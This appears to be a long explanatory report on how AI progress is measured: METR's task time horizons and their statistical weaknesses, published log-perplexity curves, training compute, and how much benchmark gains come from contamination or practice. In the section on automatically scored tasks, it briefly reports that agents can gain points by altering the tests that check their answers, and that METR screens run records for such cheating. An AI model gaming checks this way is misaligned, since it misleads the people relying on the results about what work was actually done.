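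METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for a model rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time, which may not be true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted jointly to 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. The curve predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's formula did. It rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

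GPT-4 is in the flat part, where a slight change in ability or in the choice of tasks can change the horizon a lot. This may be why its estimate dropped so much in January. The flat part also accounts for much of GPT-5's lead. On the revised figures, GPT-5 is 5.9 doublings ahead of GPT-4, and 3.1 of those lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes. "Sixty-one times" is a correct ratio of human times, but it overstates how much the model improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, since release dates are not used to calculate them.

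### Running out of long tasks

Estimating the 50% point of the curve requires failures as well as successes. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

These are also the tasks whose human times are least certain. Professionals had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in the January set, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The original set had six such timed tasks, despite having 17 fewer tasks of that length. Paying several experts to spend days on each task is expensive, and some of the experts will fail.

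By February METR (2026) already described the revised task set as nearly saturated. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is now estimated at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR (2026) traced the error corrected in March to regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape, and noted that such choices matter more as hard tasks run out.

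On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos remained the latest addition for six months. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon estimate. METR said that it had limited capacity and published estimates once it could stand behind them.

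*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's new results on an expanded set of tasks. The additions include more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR is therefore still using the measure, but the longest human times are again estimates, and the November post's full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

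The time horizon of one working week reported for GPT-6 Astra and the doubling time of 3.6 months both come from this set. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from a 40-hour week to a month takes about two doublings, which would take a little over seven months at the new rate.

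### Higher success rates

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected after the Mythos result that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. He added that Mythos had reached the limit of METR's tasks only at that success rate, so a stricter standard would leave plenty of room to measure progress.

METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are far shorter. In the 2025 paper they were between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% figures. The four-hour model in the worked example above has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. The gap was even wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that older models had done about as well at 80%. Opus 4.5 had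 become better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, so its success curve was unusually flat, with a slope of about 0.4.

METR replies that the choice of success rate changes the length of the time horizon but not how fast it grows. In the first paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. Claude Mythos Preview later reached an 80% horizon of about four hours.

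Neither Marcus nor METR has data for 95% or 99% reliability. On the example curve, the 99% horizon of a four-hour model is about 70 seconds, so METR would need many tasks of around a minute, nearly all of them free of flaws. In a set of 100, a single broken task would account for the one failure that 99% reliability allows. METR forecasts that the trend at 99% will resemble the others. For someone deciding which tasks to give an unsupervised agent, the length of the horizon at high reliability matters more than its trend, but METR can't yet measure that length.

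### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

A program scores nearly all the tasks used to estimate the horizons of models up to Mythos. This keeps the results consistent, but it also lets an agent earn points without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that checks its answer. METR searches the records of each run for signs of such cheating, using keywords, language models and human readers. Several reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them. Any cheating they miss makes the estimated horizon too long, especially for the longest horizons, which depend on only a few tasks.

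Automatic scoring also misses faults that a colleague would notice, such as poor documentation or code that is impossible to maintain. METR found that agents succeeded substantially less often when people judged the work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues had already rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

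How long a task takes also depends on what the worker already knows. METR's testers started each task without prior context, as a new contractor would. In a small experiment on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon covers work that an experienced maintainer does in roughly 7 to 24 minutes. METR recommends reading the figures as the time a newcomer would need.

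Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these figures into horizons if each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. The estimate is rough because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to delegate. It still suggests that the horizon on real work is growing at close to METR's rate. However, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about 18 times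 as long as the October figure. That ratio is at the upper end of the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, so lack of background could explain most of the difference.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much harsher conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates derived from METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied. The sketch above, extended to 80%, also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. OpenAI's curve flattened as it rose, so agents improved a lot on long tasks but still failed short ones too often for anyone to stop checking. METR's claim that the success rate does not affect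 the trend holds for its own tasks up to 2025, but seems not to hold for this work.

How long a task takes people is only part of what makes it hard. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

Time horizons vary even more outside software. METR's 2025 comparison of other fields found similar exponential growth, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if human time barely predicted success on them, with a slope below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because a horizon would mean little there. This left out some fields, so the finding of similar growth applies to work in which longer tasks are reliably harder. For benchmarks with only an overall score available, METR had to assume the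 slope of 0.6 from its software tasks.

The November update includes some tasks that cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 and some other recent models reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the move to such tasks and was not surprised by the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

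## Prediction error and training compute

Researchers can measure prediction error without writing questions, timing experts or grading answers. They take text that a model has never seen and check how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. Measures such as the time horizon, by contrast, need problems hard enough for the best models, and these problems keep running out.

Developers have long used this measure internally, but they kept the results secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published a series running from GPT-3.5 to its newest models. Anthropic published its own in December.

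### From probabilities to perplexity

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If the model was certain and correct, the error is zero. The average error over N tokens is the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are therefore the same thing, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains.

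Suppose a text reads "She opened the door slowly". After "She opened the", a model gives "door" a probability of 0.5, and then gives "slowly" 0.2. The two errors are 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16, about the same as if the model had given equal probability to three tokens at each step.

### OpenAI's series

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data. Pachocki gives approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The more exact values below come from the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which covers Anthropic's reply.

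| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The last two columns assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean over all tokens.

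The increase from 37% to 47% over four and a half years applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a sequence. GPT-6.2 Astra's probability of predicting a 20-token line of code exactly is typically about 100 times GPT-3.5's.

Pachocki connects these values to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written intermediate steps. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He says it was also unclear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the values they did.

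In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this history but questions what it proves. Almost everything about these models improves over time, so a fall in log-perplexity will coincide with new abilities whether or not it causes them. There are too few models to tell whether it does.

### Almost three years of flat pretraining

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's main models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over much the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 122 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

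Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point with numbers. He compared log-perplexity with the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 reports the results:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
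| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while log-perplexity falls by only 0.002, so pretraining can hardly explain the rise. This fits Epoch AI's observation that the faster growth of its own index from April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

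GPT-4.5 had a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o but little reasoning training. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, so the larger run helped. It scores 12 points lower than o3, although it predicts text better.

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their recent large training runs. According to one report, OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The published values are consistent with a smaller improvement. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took nearly twice as long to arrive.

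Pretraining research continued even while the line was flat, as developers used better methods to make models cheaper. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the company's previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on several benchmarks at a fifth of the price per output token. It also predicted text better, with a log-perplexity of 0.279 against 0.295. If a company gets the same prediction error from a smaller model, its researchers have made progress and its customers benefit, but the line stays flat.

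### The fall in 2026

Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and that GPT-5.5 reached about the level of GPT-4.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The uncertainty is large, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

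The sevenfold figure also depends on what counts as the earlier pace. Nearly all of the fall before 2026 happened in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the year between their releases, the fall was about 0.08 a year, half the 2026 rate. If it is measured over the six months or so between the ends of their training runs, the rate was about 0.16 a year, the same as in 2026. Both rates are rough because they rest on two rounded values. Still, OpenAI's base models seem to have improved quickly, then barely at all for almost three years, then quickly again, so a single line through the first four years averages a fast period with a slow one.

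OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI automating its work. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Whatever the cause, capability indices did not speed up nearly as much. METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Two models could therefore predict equally well but differ greatly in how much they gain from writing more before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual research.

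### Problems with the curve

Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means that it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal only about 0.86 per old token, and the chart would not show a real improvement of 0.05.

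This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain why the line stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3, which use the same tokenizer. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the original file:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft can already compare its model directly with OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test text. Its MAI-2 Base scores 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's numbers are on a different scale, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

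The choice of text is a more serious weakness. All of OpenAI's values come from one company's code, so a developer could lower its model's score by training on more or better code, without making the model any better at law or medicine. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to any later change in the mix of training data. OpenAI and its rivals have put great effort into programming, which may explain part of the drop in scores in 2026.

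Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's view, doubts it but thinks it is possible, because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard file raises the error for all of them. It would matter more if the newest models had trained on similar code. Anthropic's curve, which uses different data, also turns from nearly flat to falling in 2026, so a fault in OpenAI's sample is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

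Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go, either. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, and no model could predict it perfectly. Only the error above that floor can be removed, and the size of an improvement depends on where the floor is:

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's removable error | GPT-6.2 Astra's removable error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.761 | 16% |
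| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.461 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.161 | 48% |

Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, with each small gain representing a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but his claim makes the measure harder to check, because if log-perplexity improves more slowly in the future, that could mean either that progress has slowed or that models are near the floor.

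Kaplan lists several other technical choices that can shift the score without affecting the finished product, including how a developer shrinks the model's adjustments near the end of training. A company that wanted a worse score could get one while losing almost no business, since customers don't pay for low log-perplexity. He raises this because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on the measure. Small differences in score between two models may therefore have little to do with ability. A model that predicts text well also predicts people's common mistakes, and Google DeepMind researchers objected, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

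The measure still has an advantage over benchmarks. It scores GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same text, so comparing them doesn't require a chain of overlapping tests, and neither score is close to a known maximum. It is best suited to comparing one company's base models over time.

### What the training runs cost in compute

Training compute measures the resources that go into a model instead of what comes out. For most language models, a standard approximation is:

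training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations for training. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an eightfold increase, but both estimates could be far off.

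Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI used the relationship between compute and prediction error to forecast its score. It described the method in the GPT-4 technical report. The formula is:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the log-perplexity, C is the compute and c is the floor. Because b is negative, the error above the floor shrinks by the same fraction each time compute doubles. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from small models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final error on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

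OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a subset of the HumanEval programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to forecast. For example, larger models had been getting worse at a task that requires judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Forecasting a model's log-perplexity is therefore much easier than forecasting what it will be able to do.

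The same kind of formula gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4. If the eightfold increase in compute explains the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.91, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 by compute alone would take about 80 times GPT-4's compute with a floor of zero, or almost 400 times with a floor of 0.6. The true requirement is probably higher, because GPT-4 also benefited from better methods than GPT-3.5.

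OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for Astra. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. More than three and a half years after GPT-4, 10²⁶ operations is less than five times the estimate of its training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, so some of the most capable models fall below it.

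### More ability from the same compute

If compute grew less than fivefold, better methods must account for much of the improvement. Researchers call this improvement in methods algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers used data on models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months.

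GPT-6.2 Astra came out 44 months after GPT-4. At one halving every eight months, methods would have become about 45 times as efficient over that period, though the interval allows anything from nine to 450 times. Five times the compute, used 45 times as efficiently, would equal about 225 GPT-4 training runs, which is between the 80 and 400 calculated above. The agreement is loose because the comparison combines one company's compute with another's prediction error and extends an old trend, but it shows that a modest training run in 2026 could plausibly produce a much better base model than GPT-4.

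The Epoch AI researchers found that growth in compute contributed more to progress up to 2023 than better methods did. Kaplan thinks better methods have driven most of the recent gains. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data. Counting only the operations in the final run leaves out most of this compute.

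Post-training is a further complication, because it can raise a model's scores without more pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models that anyone can download, and tested some 2,400 more. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. The curve describes what good post-training can achieve, ignoring a few extreme results.

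They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If methods improve, more than 2% of the newer models should exceed the old limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Old limit still held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56% | Yes |
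| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard school-competition mathematics | 54% | No |

On the first four benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it allows up to 4% of models to exceed the limit, twice the intended 2%. Accounting for compute did improve the predictions. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 percentage points with the curve and 3.6 with a single limit that ignored compute.

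Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters kept rising, from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models still scored clearly higher. Before post-training, models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

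This fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's series. Knowledge depends heavily on pretraining, while post-training can greatly improve mathematical reasoning without any change in log-perplexity. But the mathematical gains appeared mainly among models with the most pretraining compute, which can include a model with few parameters if its developer trains it on enough text. Most of the study's models are well behind the frontier, so its limits for science and general knowledge may not hold for the leading companies' proprietary reasoning models.

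## How much of the gain comes from familiar questions

Post-training can raise a model's mathematics scores substantially while its prediction error stays flat, possibly because developers train it on material that resembles the tests. A coverage gain is a higher score that comes from training on more items or task types like those tested. New competence is success on tasks whose solutions the model could not have taken from similar training examples. Both raise benchmark scores, so a higher score alone does not distinguish between them.

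### Three ways a question can be familiar

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that has seen a question and its answer can get it right by recall alone. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its published results.

A close copy of a test question in the training data helps a model almost as much as an exact copy. One question in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. If the training data has the same problem about Maria, with 4 pages and 3 friends, a model can reuse the steps and swap the numbers. Developers often look for contamination by searching for matching text, but *BAITBENCH*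 (2026) points out that such a search can miss a paraphrase.

A model can practise a type of task without seeing any of the test questions. GSM8K comes with 7,473 practice problems, separate from its 1,319 test problems, and OpenAI included some of the practice problems in GPT-4's pretraining data to improve its mathematical reasoning. A model trained on such problems learns what the questions look like and how to lay out an answer, which helps mainly on this test. It also learns to split a word problem into steps and do the arithmetic. A child who learned these skills from a workbook would have learned some mathematics, so part of the gain from practice reflects real ability.

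### The argument that GPT-4's gains were coverage gains

Sceptics of GPT-4's improvement can argue as follows.

1. GPT-4's training data contained test items or task types like those tested.
2. Scores fall when the items are new or altered.
3. So part of the measured gain is a coverage gain.
4. So all of it is.

Step 1 is true. Step 2 is true of many tests, though the drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. Step 3 is very likely right, but step 2 alone is not enough to show it, because a gain is a difference between two models. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both lose 20 points on altered questions, GPT-4's lead does not change. To find out how much of the lead depends on familiarity, researchers have to test both models on both the original and the altered questions. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, and most results from such comparisons contradict step 4.

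### What OpenAI found in GPT-4's training data

OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each test question, picked three 50-character stretches at random and searched the pretraining data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three matched, then recalculated many of GPT-4's scores without those questions.

| Test | Questions matched | GPT-4, all questions | GPT-4, unmatched questions |
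|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 of 170 | 165 of 170 |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 73% | 60% |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| GSM8K | About 1% | 92.0% | Not given |
| MMLU | About 0.6% | 86.4% | Not given |

Removing the matched questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the matched questions right and 84% of the others, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The 13-point drop in English Literature is based on only ten unmatched questions.

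These figures limit how much of the gain verbatim leaks can explain. If GPT-4 answered every matched MMLU question from memory and would otherwise have got them all wrong, leaks would account for 0.6 points of its 16.4-point lead over GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, dropping the matched problems reduces the 18.9-point lead by 1.4 points.

The search missed reworded questions. It covered only the question text, so a match does not mean that the training data also contained the answer. OpenAI did not check the post-training data, which it considered too small to matter. It also gave no overlap figures for GPT-3.5, so nobody can compare the two models' exposure.

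For the same reasons, it is easy to read too much into high overlap figures. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits for overlap with training data that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3 and over 16% of MMLU for Meta's Llama 2. But GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on both of its AP English exams even though most of the questions matched its training data.

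A text search cannot measure how much a model gained from practice on a type of task. OpenAI included GSM8K practice problems in GPT-4's training data, along with some from MATH, a harder benchmark. It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between a result on an unfamiliar task and a result after training for that benchmark. Of GPT-4's published results, its 35-point lead on GSM8K is therefore the most likely to include a large gain from this kind of practice.

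### Questions written after the training data

Testers don't need to search the training data for their questions if the questions are newer than the data. For the first versions of GPT-4, the data ended in September 2021. In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't explain that gap, and a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. Anyone who tested GPT-4 only on the old problems would have concluded that it was a competent contest programmer.

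GPT-4's very low Codeforces rating already measured its performance on unfamiliar problems, because it came from ten recent contests in which OpenAI found no problems that matched the training data.

The drop was much smaller on JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 33.8% on questions from the 2023 exam, which it could not have seen, and 39.6% on older ones. Some of the older exams were easier, which accounts for part of the six-point difference.

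The evidence from Polish medical exams is similar. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports that the authorities published these specialist exams in April 2023, after the training data of the early GPT-4 versions ended. The study also used a later version, with data up to December 2023, which could have seen the questions. That version was unlikely to have learned the answers, because the answer keys were in separate files that listed only question numbers and letters.

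The kind of question probably explains much of the contrast. Complete solutions to old contest problems are easy to find online, but a new problem needs a new program. A new medical question usually draws on facts that many textbooks and websites repeat.

### The same tasks under different rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 11 tasks under the usual rules and under altered ones. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and nine is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, so the answer is 63. The method is the same, but base-9 sums are far rarer in text.

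The table shows seven of the tasks, with the percentage correct under the usual and the altered rule. The last two columns give GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 in percentage points.

| Task | Altered rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain, usual rule | Gain, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 99.0 to 9.8 | 98.2 to 38.6 | −0.8 | 28.8 |
| Writing programs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 68.9 to 25.1 | 82.5 to 40.5 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
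| Logical deduction | Premises defy common sense | 65.4 to 42.0 | 98.8 to 82.7 | 33.4 | 40.7 |
| The card game SET | One rule reversed | 37 to 7 | 100 to 61 | 63 | 54 |
| Drawing with code | Upside down | 46 to 7 | 86 to 51 | 40 | 44 |
| Checking chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 60.2 to 48.9 | 87.8 to 53.6 | 27.6 | 4.7 |
| Locating objects by compass direction | Map turned 180° | 82 to 29 | 98 to 9 | 16 | −20 |

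Both models did worse in every row, often much worse, which is strong evidence for step 2. But the drop was not consistently smaller for the newer model than for GPT-3.5. It shrank from 89 points to 60 on addition, barely changed on programming, and grew from 30 points to 39 on SET, although GPT-3.5 started from a much lower score there.

The last two columns matter more for the argument. If GPT-4 had improved only by learning the usual versions better, its gain on the altered versions would be close to zero. In five of the seven rows, the gain on the altered version is nearly as large as the gain on the usual one, or larger. Base-9 addition is the most striking case, because GPT-4 improved on it while the ordinary test was already saturated and showed no progress.

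The results for chess and the turned map do fit the coverage argument. GPT-4 scored 53.6% on the chess task, where guessing scores 50%, so it had learned a lot about normal openings but almost nothing that carried over. It did worse than GPT-3.5 on the map. Wu and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that larger models rely more heavily on patterns in their training text when a task contradicts those patterns.

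The altered versions are imperfect controls. Some are also harder for people, at least under time pressure. GPT-3.5 sometimes misinterpreted the new rule, and named the next number in base 9 correctly only 77% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4. The altered tasks are also not entirely new. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, so it probably benefited from having more examples of those bases in its training data.

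With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%, closing much of the gap with its 99.9% accuracy in base 10. The examples did not retrain the model, so it already had much of what it needed for base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on tasks where the rules stay the same and only the likelihood of the answer changes. One task was a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The researchers still find it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode such a cipher at all.

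The same team tested o1 in 2024. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer or the task was common, so reasoning training had reduced the effect without removing it.

### New copies of a school mathematics test

By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. They took unusual care to match the difficulty. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

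The largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral scored lower on them at almost every size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini families showed little or no drop, so leading models could by then do school arithmetic on unpublished problems.

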